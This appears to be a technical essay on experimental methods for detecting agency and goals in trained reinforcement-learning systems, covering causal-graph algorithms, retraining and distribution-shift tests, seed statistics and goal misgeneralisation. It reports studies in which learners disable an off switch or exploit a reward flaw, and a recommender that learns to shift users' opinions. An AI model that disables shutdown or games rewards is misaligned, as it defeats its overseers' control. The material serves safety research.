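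In the fourth row, the modeller records only where the mouse ends up and whether it gets the cheese. When the cheese moves from mostly right to mostly left, the share of episodes in which the mouse ends up on the right falls from 75% to 25%. The algorithms label position as the decision because it responds to the cheese distribution, and would stop responding if position no longer affected whether the mouse gets the cheese. In this model, slips on the ice are part of the mouse's choice.

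Kenton and colleagues give a similar example whose variables are a thermometer's blueprint, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings. When all three are included, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, and the utility if correctness is left out. They consider each result reasonable in its context, since a designer can sensibly be said to choose a blueprint to get the right kind of thermometer. The consequences are more serious with a trained network, because readers may take the utility label as a description of the network's goal. An experimenter who includes a variable for whether the tests pass, but not for whether the program works, could report that a model's goal is to pass tests, even if the model would stop trying to pass them once they no longer indicated working code.

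The algorithms still find one agent in all four rows of the table, which fits Zachary Kenton's guess that merging variables affects the labels more than whether an agent appears. The paper says more cautiously that the level of detail may affect whether the algorithms discover agents at all. A model can certainly miss an agent. MacDermott and colleagues describe a Mr Jones whose only modelled choice is whether to turn on his garden sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency relative to that model, although he can still walk around his garden.

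### Which variables are the rules?

In a comment on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Ryan Carey raised a more basic problem than the choice of variables, which is that a physical system does not come divided into object-level and mechanism variables. To divide it, he argued, one has to know what counts as a policy and whether any of the policy's causes count as representations of the action's influence on the world. The second requirement arises because an action can't cause itself, so the policy can respond to the action's effects only through something that stands in for them, such as a belief or a record of past results. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and how accurate the ant's belief about the battle would have to be. He doubted that these questions have objective answers.

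Tom Everitt replied that the paper should have given more prominence to an appendix that derives the division from a repeated game. Its example is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among several options and receives a reward each time. The graph starts with two rounds, each with a choice and a reward, and each of these variables has a mechanism. The policy in round 2 depends on the choice and reward in round 1. The modeller removes the first-round choice and reward from the graph, which leaves an arrow directly from the first reward rule to the second policy. She then merges the two policies into one variable and the two reward rules into another. She measures a merged variable by observing round 2 and intervenes on it by setting it in both rounds. The resulting graph has a terminal arrow from the reward rule to the policy, and the detection algorithms label the choice as a decision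 and the reward as a utility.

This deals with the apparent loop, because the policy responds to what earlier actions achieved. It also fits reinforcement learning well, where training consists of many episodes of similar tasks. But the modeller must still know the object-level variables and where each round begins and ends. The method also doesn't obviously cover a system that adapts by planning, before it has experienced any results. A language model that does one long task has no earlier rounds to learn from, and rerunning the task from a fresh prompt doesn't create any, because nothing carries over between runs.

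Everitt said the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, just as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He gave the same answer about the ant. He also wanted to define "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves, though he called his thoughts on this half-developed. He thought humans would qualify, because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, and that the ant probably wouldn't quite. Without such a definition, almost any useful product of evolution or engineering belongs to some agent, so it matters a great deal which system the experimenter says she is testing.

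### Two readings of one recommender

In the content recommender example from Everitt et al., an unstated choice can reverse a safety conclusion. The diagram has five variables: a user's initial opinion, a model of that opinion, the post the system recommends, the user's opinion after seeing it, and the number of clicks the model predicts. The recommender takes the model as input and picks the post with the most predicted clicks.

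*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives the reasoning behind this design. A recommender has an incentive to control opinions only if its posts influence them and the changed opinions influence its objective. Rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions is meant to remove the second influence.

Whether it does depends on how engineers produce the predictions. Suppose users with their original opinions would click on 25% of mild posts and 20% of inflammatory ones, but seeing an inflammatory post shifts their opinions enough to raise its click rate to 35%. If the engineers use a fixed procedure to calculate predicted clicks from the original opinions, they predict 25% for mild posts and 20% for inflammatory ones, and the system recommends mild posts. It would do the same if posts had no effect on opinions, so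 its policy doesn't depend on its power to change them.

If the engineers instead fit the predictions to records of past clicks, the predictions include the effect of the shifted opinions, because the records do. The prediction for inflammatory posts is then 35%, and the system recommends them. If people's opinions had been fixed, the records would have shown 20% and the system would have recommended mild posts. Its policy therefore depends on how its recommendations change people, which the design was meant to prevent.

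The two readings also differ in where the system ends. An experimenter who changed how people respond to posts but kept the old click predictor would see no change in the recommendations, even in the second case. To see a change, she would have to let the engineers collect new data and refit the predictor. Kenton and colleagues conclude that safety analysis based on such diagrams is trustworthy only if the mechanisms for decisions are the only ones that depend on other mechanisms. In this example, the analyst would need to check whether the rule for predicted clicks depends on the rule for how opinions change.

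Even the correct reading would not make the recommender safe. Everitt et al. probably had in mind a procedure like the one Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt describe in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), which trains a system so that it gains nothing from changing users' preferences. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested it on simulated users, with neural networks that picked topics and were rewarded for each click. By the end of training, preferences still drifted, though less than without the procedure. People's preferences shift faster when they see the same topic more often, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them topics they like, whatever its incentives. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt could not give an ideal score for comparison, because they did not know how a recommender ought to affect people's preferences.

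## Retraining a reinforcement-learning system under changed consequences

With a reinforcement-learning system, an experimenter can follow the causal definition of an agent most closely by changing the effects of the system's actions and retraining it. She edits the simulator's rule for some outcome, or the code that computes the reward, and keeps the edit throughout training. Once the policy stops changing, she turns off any random exploration and records what the network does over many episodes. She then repeats the process with the original rule or reward code, using the same network size, learning algorithm and training time, and compares the policies.

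This is a mechanism intervention because the learning algorithm meets the new rule in every episode and can adjust to it.

### Cutting links during training

The cutting tests also have to run throughout training. In the mouse-on-ice example, seven training conditions are enough to test for both arrows into the policy and apply each cut once.

| Condition | Where the mouse ends up | Where the cheese is | Best move |
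|---|---|---|---|
| Original | where it chose, 75% of the time | right, 90% of the time | right |
| Cheese moved | where it chose, 75% of the time | right, 10% of the time | left |
| Ice changed | where it chose, 25% of the time | right, 90% of the time | left |
| Outcome cut | where it chose, 75% of the time | wherever the mouse is, in half of episodes | either |
| Outcome cut, ice changed | where it chose, 25% of the time | wherever the mouse is, in half of episodes | either |
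| Choice cut | a coin toss decides | right, 90% of the time | either |
| Choice cut, cheese moved | a coin toss decides | right, 10% of the time | either |

In the last four rows, the network gets the cheese half the time whatever it does. A network that changes direction only because of the consequences should not behave differently between the two outcome-cut conditions, or between the two choice-cut conditions.

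### The same environment, different arrows

The result also depends on how the system learns. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, compared four learning algorithms in environments where the executed action can differ from the one the policy selected, for example because a supervisor overrides it or a motor is damaged. The rule that turns selected actions into executed ones is a mechanism, so it may or may not have an arrow to the learned policy.

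Q-learning keeps a table of the estimated future reward for each action in each situation, and its policy picks the action with the highest estimate. In the version that Langlois and Everitt studied, Q-learning credits each result to the action that the environment executed. A modification changes how often each action occurs, but not what follows it. Langlois and Everitt proved that the estimates therefore converge to the same values as without modification, provided that every action keeps occurring in every situation.

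Sarsa also keeps a table, but its estimate for one action depends on which action comes next. In Virtual Sarsa, the next action is drawn from the policy. Langlois and Everitt proved that this version, like Q-learning, ends up with the policy that would be best without the modification. In Empirical Sarsa, the next action is the one the environment executes, so the learned policy accounts for modifications at later steps but not at the current one. Evolution strategies test many slightly different policies and move towards those that collect more total reward. They use no information about individual actions, so they optimise for the policy that is best given the modification.

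In one of their experiments, a learner chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it gets the one it did not choose. It can then complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the learner is in reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the learner to abort, which gives a reward of −3.

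| Learning algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |
| Best policy with no supervisor | reality | exploit | exploit | 2.8 |

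The average rewards follow from the rules of the environment. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, for ten million steps each time, and every run of the same algorithm produced the same policy. They did not train without the supervisor, but the last row shows what a learner should do in that case. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn that same policy with the supervisor present, although it brings them a large penalty. Comparing supervision with no supervision would therefore give no arrow from the supervisor's rule to their policies. The comparison would give an arrow to the first choice for Empirical Sarsa and to the choice in simulation for evolution strategies.

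The algorithms divided the same way in two small grid worlds. In one, the learner can disable an off switch that might otherwise stop it from reaching its goal. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which the environment replaces 90% of its actions with random ones that mostly lead away from the goal. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone and drank the whisky, whereas Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Jan Leike and colleagues had seen a similar difference between Q-learning and Sarsa, and suggested that it depended on whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following. Virtual Sarsa is evidence against this explanation, because it learns about its own policy but behaves like Q-learning.

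Q-learning can also give either result, depending on what it records as the action. Suppose the ice reverses most of the mouse's moves (p = 0.25) and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the learner records the direction in which the mouse actually moved, moving right leads to the cheese 90% of the time and moving left 10%. It learns to choose right, as it would on the firmer floor, and gets the cheese in only 30% of episodes. If it records the direction the mouse chose, it learns to choose left, which gets the cheese in 70% of episodes. The arrow from the iciness to the policy exists only in the second case. Langlois and Everitt make the same point about the whisky, which Q-learning would learn to avoid if it recorded the actions its policy selected.

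A learner that records actual movements would also fail the choice cut, in which a coin toss decides where the mouse goes. Moves towards the side where the cheese usually is earn more reward, so the learner's choice still depends on the cheese's location even though that choice has no effect. The algorithms would then report no agent, although on the original floor this learner gets the cheese 70% of the time and adjusts if the cheese moves.

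Kenton and colleagues also analyse modified actions. Their graph has an arrow from the override rule to the policy, because a policy that ignored overrides would generally be suboptimal. The arrow is correct for the ideal agents in Assumption 2, but the graph for a learning algorithm that does not meet the assumption can have different arrows. Each graph therefore describes a particular learner in a particular environment.

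Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning usually use policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that led to more reward. Langlois and Everitt tested a simple one, REINFORCE, in an environment where three actions give rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The environment modifies the policy's choices so that the more probability the policy gives an action, the less likely that action is to occur. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the first action and earned −0.46 on average. Evolution strategies gave the worst action a probability of 65% and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the first two actions and earned −0.54, less than the 0 it would have earned by choosing at random.

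Without the modification, REINFORCE should settle on the first action, so its policy depends on the modification, but not in a way that helps it. Algorithm 1 would still draw an arrow because it checks only whether the policy changes. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE to later work, and their convergence proofs cover only learners that store their estimates in a table. A developer who trains a neural network with a policy-gradient method must therefore run the experiment to find out which arrows exist.

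### Telling a response from seed noise

Neural networks trained under identical conditions can end up with different policies, because training starts from random weights and usually involves random actions. A number called the seed determines these random choices. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that results may vary significantly with the seed alone, and that researchers commonly report an average over just a few runs. To attribute a difference to the changed rule, an experimenter needs to train several networks in each condition, each with its own seed.

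Suppose a researcher trains four networks with the cheese mostly on the right and four with it mostly on the left, then measures how often each network goes right.

| Condition | Share of episodes in which each network goes right | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese mostly on the right | 99%, 98%, 95%, 62% | 88.5% |
| Cheese mostly on the left | 41%, 8%, 3%, 2% | 13.5% |

An exact permutation test gives the p-value, the probability of a gap of at least 75 percentage points if the cheese made no difference. The two labels would then be arbitrary, and all 70 ways of dividing the eight networks into two groups of four would be equally likely. Only the actual division and the one with the labels swapped give a gap that large, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029. With three networks per condition there are only 20 divisions, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20 = 0.10.

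| Networks per condition | Possible divisions | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0022 |
| 7 | 3,432 | 0.00058 |

Testing many arrows requires a stricter threshold. With 30 pairs of variables and one comparison each, an experimenter can keep the chance of any false arrow below 5% by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by 30, which gives about 0.0017. She needs at least seven networks per condition to meet it, or up to 420 in total if no two comparisons share a condition. Holm's method relaxes the threshold after each arrow it accepts, but it starts at the same 0.0017, so six networks per condition would also be too few.

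*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained on random rewards, uses Holm's method and counts each training seed as one observation. The paper notes that 200 evaluation questions are not equivalent to 200 independent seeds. Similarly, 10,000 episodes from one mouse network measure that network's policy precisely but count as only one observation of what training produces.

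That study also pairs runs that share a seed and tests the differences within pairs. An experimenter could do the same by giving each seed's network the same initial weights in both conditions. Pairing can remove some of the noise, but it allows fewer rearrangements, because the test can only swap the two members of each pair. She would need at least six pairs to get a p-value below 0.05, and at least eleven to get one below 0.0017.

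A t-test, which compares averages assuming that they follow a bell curve, has no such lower limit. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how many seeds a t-test needs and shows that the test's error rates can be inaccurate when its assumptions fail. The mouse networks fit those assumptions poorly, since most of them go right almost always or almost never.

Training too few networks makes an arrow harder to find but makes the choice cut easier to pass, because in that test the absence of a response supports the claim of agency. With three networks per condition and a significance threshold of 0.05, every system would pass, including the toy whose sensor turns it towards the cheese. The experimenter should decide in advance how large a change would matter, perhaps 20 percentage points, and train enough networks to rule out a change of that size.

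### Why a real response might not appear

An intervention can be too weak for the network to learn from. Moving the cheese from q = 0.9 to q = 0.4 reverses the mouse's best move, but going left then succeeds 55% of the time and going right 45%. A learner would have to try each direction about 200 times before the gap was twice its standard error. If the cheese moves to q = 0.1 instead, the success rates are 70% and 30%, and about 11 tries of each direction are enough.

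The network also has to try the alternatives. A new network that goes each way equally often would get those 11 tries of each direction in about 22 episodes, but one already trained to go right 99% of the time would need about 1,100 episodes to go left 11 times. Starting each condition from new weights avoids this, but often takes too much compute for a large model. When actions are modified, an override can also prevent an action from ever occurring. Langlois and Everitt point out that the usual method of exploration, taking a random action some of the time, does not guarantee that every action gets tried in such an environment, so they built the 10% chance of getting the opposite choice into the simulation experiment.

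Unfinished training can also hide a response. In that experiment, Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa at first chose reality and completed the task, but none of them did so by the end. Evolution strategies needed orders of magnitude more training than the others to find their final policy. In the off-switch environment, individual runs of Virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies, probably because the learning rate was fixed, so a single measurement at the end could have recorded either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* averages over several saved versions of each network before comparing seeds, which would reduce this problem.

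A single network that fails to learn can hide the effect. If the network that went right 41% of the time had gone right 70% of the time, four of the 70 divisions would give a gap at least as large as the observed one, and the p-value would rise to 0.057. Stopping training too early can also produce a false response if the networks in one condition learn more slowly. It helps to include a change that any working learner should respond to, such as rewarding the mouse for missing the cheese. If that doesn't change the policy, the experimenter can't conclude anything from a lack of response to other changes.

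### False responses from ties

When several policies earn the same reward, the one a network learns may depend only on its random seed. A permutation test accounts for this variation, but which one the network learns can also depend on the experimental condition.

Suppose the experimenter runs the choice cut with a floor that always carries the mouse to the right, instead of in a direction set by a coin toss. The mouse then gets the cheese in 90% of episodes when the cheese is mostly on the right and in 10% when it is mostly on the left. After each reward, the simplest policy-gradient method makes the action the network just took more likely. In the 90% condition, frequent rewards reinforce the network's early random choices, and it quickly settles on one direction, left or right. In the 10% condition this takes much longer. After the same amount of training, about half of all choices across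 networks are "right" in both conditions, but individual networks favour one direction more strongly in the 90% condition.

A comparison of averages would miss this difference, but Algorithm 1 compares whole distributions. With exact data, it would therefore find a response, remove the terminal label and fail to report a real decision. The coin toss prevents this error by setting the reward rate to 50% in both conditions. Policy-gradient methods that subtract the average reward before updating should also be less affected.

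Another solution is to give the learner a rule for settling ties. The tabular learners in Langlois and Everitt took the first of the tied actions in a fixed order, much as Assumption 3 requires. For neural networks, the experimenter can add a term to the training objective. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied systems that learn only to avoid being stopped by a human supervisor. Many policies can do this equally well. For example, a simulated lander can avoid being stopped by landing gently or by never approaching the ground. They proved that adding a suitable term (a regulariser) selects one of these policies, even when the term's weight is close to zero. A bonus for randomness selects the most random of the tied policies, while a penalty for departing from an earlier policy keeps the learner close to it.

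With a bonus for randomness, the ideal mouse would go right half the time in all four cut conditions. The bonus would also make weak interventions easier to detect. At a weight of 0.1, the mouse goes right 98% of the time at q = 0.9 and 73% of the time at q = 0.6, although right is the better move in both cases. However, the mouse no longer maximises reward alone, so Theorem 1 does not strictly apply to it.

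### No published run on a deep network

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a run of Algorithms 1 and 2 on a deep neural network. Kenton and colleagues say an experimenter can carry out their procedure "in principle and under some assumptions". Langlois and Everitt's experiments came close to the retraining step but did not include the cutting tests or produce a mechanised causal graph.

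Later work on detecting agents has mostly used other methods. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the procedure requires someone to label the mechanisms by hand and gives only a yes-or-no answer. They propose a numerical score and test it on policies in a 4 × 10 grid world. They leave studying behaviour under interventions to future work. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) uses neural networks to detect agents. It trains one agent on a task, then checks how well a model with a similar structure predicts changes in the world on the assumption that an agent is causing them. Because the method works from observation, it doesn't test whether the supposed agent would adapt if its actions had different effects.

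The compute needed for training can explain why there has been no full run on a large model, but not why there has been none on a small one. The mouse world has four deterministic rules for the floor and four for the cheese, which makes 16 training conditions. Seven networks per condition would be 112 networks, all very small. Comparing every pair of floor rules under each cheese rule, and every pair of cheese rules under each floor rule, takes 48 comparisons. This requires a significance threshold of about 0.001, which seven networks per condition can reach.

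## Using distribution shift to test a trained policy

Retraining takes a lot of computing time even for fairly small networks. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) needed about 30 hours on a graphics processor to train each network on simple video games. At that rate, the 112 networks in the full mouse experiment would take about 3,400 hours if each had to learn a video game. An experimenter who already has a trained network can instead leave its weights unchanged and record what it does in situations unlike those it trained on. This difference between training and test situations is called a distribution shift.

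Let M be the training environment, M′ a changed version of it, and π(M) the policy that training in M produces. A shift test compares how π(M) behaves in M with how it behaves in M′. Retraining instead compares π(M) with π(M′), the policy that training in M′ produces. A shift test doesn't show what π(M′) would be, because it changes the environment only after the policy is fixed, even if the change holds in every test episode.

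A shift test can show which features of a situation a trained network's behaviour depends on, but not whether the network would have learned a different policy if its actions had had different consequences during training.

### A coin in the wrong place

In the game CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained networks on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right end, next to a wall. They then tested the frozen networks on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The networks still got past the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

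In goal misgeneralisation, a network keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it were maximising a different reward from the one used in training. In a capability failure, the network stops doing anything sensible.

Counting collected coins is a poor way to detect goal misgeneralisation, because a player running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference could reflect the trained network's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When it missed a coin, it kept moving right. Langosco and colleagues calculated a similar baseline by making the coin invisible and counting how often the network ran into it anyway.

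The network might have been moving right or heading for the wall where the coin used to be. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The network reached it 114 times and went through every time, so it was moving right. The training method also learns a second function, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and its estimates did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. The policy and the critic had therefore learned to follow different features, although they were trained together and shared part of a network.

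Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of networks with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. When just 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin, the networks went for the coin much more reliably in the tests. Changing the rule for placing the coin during training therefore changes the policy that training produces, even though the shift test showed that the frozen network from the standard levels does not respond to the coin's location.

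### Mazes, keys and colours

In a maze version of the experiment, the network learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner. As the region grew, the networks got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. CoinRun seems to need less variation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports that a network trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere.

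In a second maze, the network was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the network had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out trials where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. The training rewards had not favoured either choice, so it is debatable whether this counts as a mistake, but the test does show that the policy relied more on colour than on shape.

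A third environment had keys and chests, and only opening a chest gave a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. The test reversed this ratio. The network still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the edge of the screen. Its behaviour was directed at keys, which had only been a means to reward during training.

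Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran this kind of test on a much larger scale. They trained 108 networks to reach one coloured shape in a maze, or first one and then another. They then put each network in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. To check whether a network's choices were consistent, they gave each object a score so that

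P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted, for 89.73% of the rest, which object the network would reach more often. Networks that were merely confused by unfamiliar mazes would be unlikely to choose so consistently.

Shape generally mattered more than colour in these mazes, whereas Langosco and colleagues' network preferred colour. Brown and Young found that some features guided behaviour more strongly than others, with a cross the strongest and black the weakest, so testing a single pair of objects can't show whether networks in general prefer shape or colour. They also found that a preference for a feature learned in the first stage of training persisted after the second, even when the second goal lacked that feature, so a test of the final network reflects its whole training history.

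Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts a network's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. The model has 57 fitted parameters for 298 networks. When they fitted it only to networks trained in one stage, it also predicted the preferences of networks trained in two. The model could partly replace retraining, because it predicts the preferences a different training history would have produced. However, they trained only one network per training sequence, and used one architecture and one learning algorithm.

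### How rare the telling situations can be

Langosco and colleagues' 2% figure is not a general threshold. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) separate the true goal from a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner where the cheese usually is. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is ideal for the proxy goal can do badly on the true goal in that level.

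Suppose the total reward on each level is between 0 and 1, and a share α of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy is also optimal for the true goal on the other levels, and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If training only gets within ε of the best possible average reward, and α ≤ ε, training could end with this policy. The argument shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible, but not how likely it is.

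Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α, the share of training levels that were distinguishing, from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Networks in a maze with cheese usually in the corner misgeneralised until α reached about 10%, as did networks in a keys-and-chests maze. When the cheese was usually on a dish, an α of 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralisation.

They also tested training methods that keep choosing the levels where the network has the highest regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward it gets. In the corner maze, all of these methods avoided misgeneralisation at α = 1%. The strongest method, which calculated the best achievable reward exactly, avoided it in all three environments at every positive α they tried. A tester could similarly search for high-regret levels instead of moving objects at random. But regret is also high where the network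 has lost its skills, so the tester would still have to find out why it failed.

### DeepMind's experiments on black-box agents

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) explicitly treated shift tests as causal experiments in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*. Their DeepMind technical report has six small case studies in which an analyst can run a trained agent in a simulator but does not know how it was trained.

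In one experiment, an agent walks through a T-shaped maze to reach a reward pill at one of the two ends. Agent A trained only in mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, always indicated the pill's location. Agent B trained with all four combinations of floor and location. In mazes that matched A's training and had the pill on the left, both agents went left with an estimated probability of 0.996, so their behaviour there did not distinguish them.

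The analysts then placed the pill independently of the floor. B still went to a pill on the left with probability 0.996, but for A the figure fell to 0.536. To calculate these numbers they used a standard formula that averages over the floor types:

P(goes left | pill placed left) = P(goes left | grass, pill left) × P(grass) + P(goes left | sand, pill left) × P(sand).

An agent that follows only the floor always goes left on one floor type and never on the other. If the two types are equally common, it goes left with probability 0.5, which is close to A's result. When the analysts set the floor type instead, A's choice followed it with probability 0.996 for one type and 0.987 for the other.

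A second case study involves two agents in a square room that contains a reward. One agent trained with rewards all over the room, and the other trained with rewards only in the southern quadrant. The table gives the probability that each agent collected the reward, depending on where the analysts put it.

| Reward placed in | Trained on the whole room | Trained on the south only |
|---|---|---|
| South | 0.988 | 0.986 |
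| West | 0.988 | 0.711 |
| East | 0.987 | 0.507 |
| North | 0.985 | 0.230 |

Déletang and colleagues describe the second agent as generalising less well the further the reward is from the south. That reading is reasonable, but they recorded only whether the agent collected the reward. An agent that competently patrolled the south and ignored the rest of the room would also score badly in the north, so the analysts would need to see its path to distinguish this behaviour from poor generalisation.

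The opposite problem arises in a third case study, where a reward lies behind a door that is sometimes closed, and the agent needs a key to open it. An agent trained only with closed doors still picked up the key with probability 0.996 when the door was open, while an agent trained with both open and closed doors did so with probability 0.513. Both agents got the reward with probability 0.995 when the door was open, so a tester who looked only at reward would have missed that the first agent almost always collected a key it didn't need.

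Déletang and colleagues admit that the hard part of this approach is thinking of the right hypotheses and experiments. The maze had so few features that the floor was easy to spot as a possible cue, but they do not expect this to work in general. They also did not calculate how uncertain their estimates were.

### What success under many shifts implies

A network that copes with many distribution shifts must have learned something about how its environment works. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a precise version of this for an agent that makes one decision and then receives a utility. The shifts they consider are local interventions and mixtures of them. A local intervention resets a variable by a rule that depends only on the variable's own value, such as setting it to a constant or adding a constant to it. A mixture applies different local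 interventions with given probabilities. The agent is told which shift has occurred but cannot retrain.

If the agent's regret is at most δ under every such mixture, then its policies contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence its utility. The errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and are zero if the agent is optimal. The reconstruction may miss weak causal links when δ is above zero. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with a good enough causal model can find low-regret policies under these shifts.

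A guessing game shows why this works. A prize is behind the right door with probability q, which the experimenter does not know, and behind the left door otherwise. The agent scores 1 for guessing the correct door. The experimenter announces that she will put the prize behind the left door with probability r, and otherwise leave it where it is. "Right" is then correct with probability (1 − r)q, so an optimal agent switches to "left" when that probability falls below one half. If the agent switches at r = 0.444, the experimenter calculates that q = 0.5 / (1 − 0.444) = 0.9. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1, it might switch anywhere between r = 0.39 and r = 0.5, and the experimenter can conclude only that q is between about 0.82 and 1. The proof uses such switching points to work out the relations among all the variables.

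The theorem applies only if the best decision depends on how the environment's variables are distributed and the person reconstructing the model knows the utility function. It holds for almost all environments, except finely tuned ones in which a variable affects the utility without changing its average. The most restrictive condition is that the decision must not affect the utility by changing the environment. This rules out CoinRun and the mouse on ice, because in both the action changes the player's position, which determines the reward. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to remove this condition. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title claims the same result "even under mediation", which means for tasks that break this condition.

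The theorem gives little help in interpreting an ordinary shift test. Testers try a few shifts, not every mixture of them, which limits what they can reconstruct and what they can predict about new environments. They also often don't know the utility function, which may be what they want to find out. For example, the CoinRun network has high regret if the utility function rewards collecting the coin, and probably low regret if it rewards moving right. Finally, the theorem concerns policies that take the shift into account, and a CoinRun network's only information about whether the coin has moved is the screen image.

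### When a shift is a poor intervention

In all these experiments, the experimenters chose what to change and kept the rest the same. Shifts that happen on their own are harder to interpret. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides one step of interaction into five parts, any of which may change: the starting state, what the system observes, how its chosen actions are carried out, how the environment responds and how reward is assigned.

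Suppose a company moves a warehouse robot to a new building. The robot now starts from different places, its camera works in different light, its worn motors respond differently to commands, and the floor is more slippery. If the robot starts missing shelves, any of these four changes could be the cause. Changes can also cancel out, as they do for the mouse when the ice starts to reverse most moves and the cheese also moves to the left.

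Even when only one part has changed, the tester may not know which. A robot can miss shelves because it sees them badly or because it slips, and its recorded paths may look similar either way. If she has a simulator, she can change one part at a time. With five parts, this takes six conditions, including the original. To find every case in which changes cancel out or reinforce each other, she would need to test all 32 combinations.

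Some shifts are not naturally interventions on the environment variables. Richens and Everitt mention selection bias and changes to the set of variables. As an example of selection bias, if a tester keeps only the CoinRun levels where a network failed to get the coin, coins far from the network's usual route will be overrepresented, even though the rule for placing coins hasn't changed.

A shift can also be so large that the network's behaviour breaks down, in which case its failure provides little evidence about its goal.

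### Telling a different goal from lost competence

Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test, based on Orseau and colleagues' 2018 definition of an agent. It compares how well two sets of explanations predict a system's path: policies that pursue some goal, and devices, which are simple rules for turning observations into actions. A system misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low but the goal-based policies explain its path better than devices do. On a 20 × 20 grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position came from an agent. For a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the probability was 0.0674. Langosco and colleagues constructed these paths by hand to imitate the two kinds of failure, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

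For a real network, the experiments above suggest a more practical checklist:

1. Write down the rival goals before testing, and choose levels where they call for different behaviour. A readable policy can suggest rivals. In a case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a policy in the form of a decision tree had clearly not learned the general goal, and tests with the goal and the lava in new places could then check this.
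2. Change one feature at a time.
3. Record where the network goes and how each episode ends, as well as its reward.
4. Estimate how often a network that ignored the intended goal would reach it by accident.
5. Run a control in which the level looks just as unfamiliar but the rival goals still agree.
6. If several goals still fit, look for a change that separates them, as the permeable wall did.
7. Test networks from several training seeds before making claims about the training method.

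For example, suppose two CoinRun networks trained with the coin at the end of the level give these results. The numbers are invented.

| Test | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end: gets the coin | 96% | 96% |
| Coin moved: gets the coin | 58% | 58% |
| Coin moved: reaches the end without the coin | 37% | 4% |
| Coin moved: dies or gets stuck | 5% | 38% |
| Coin moved and invisible: touches it anyway | 56% | 55% |
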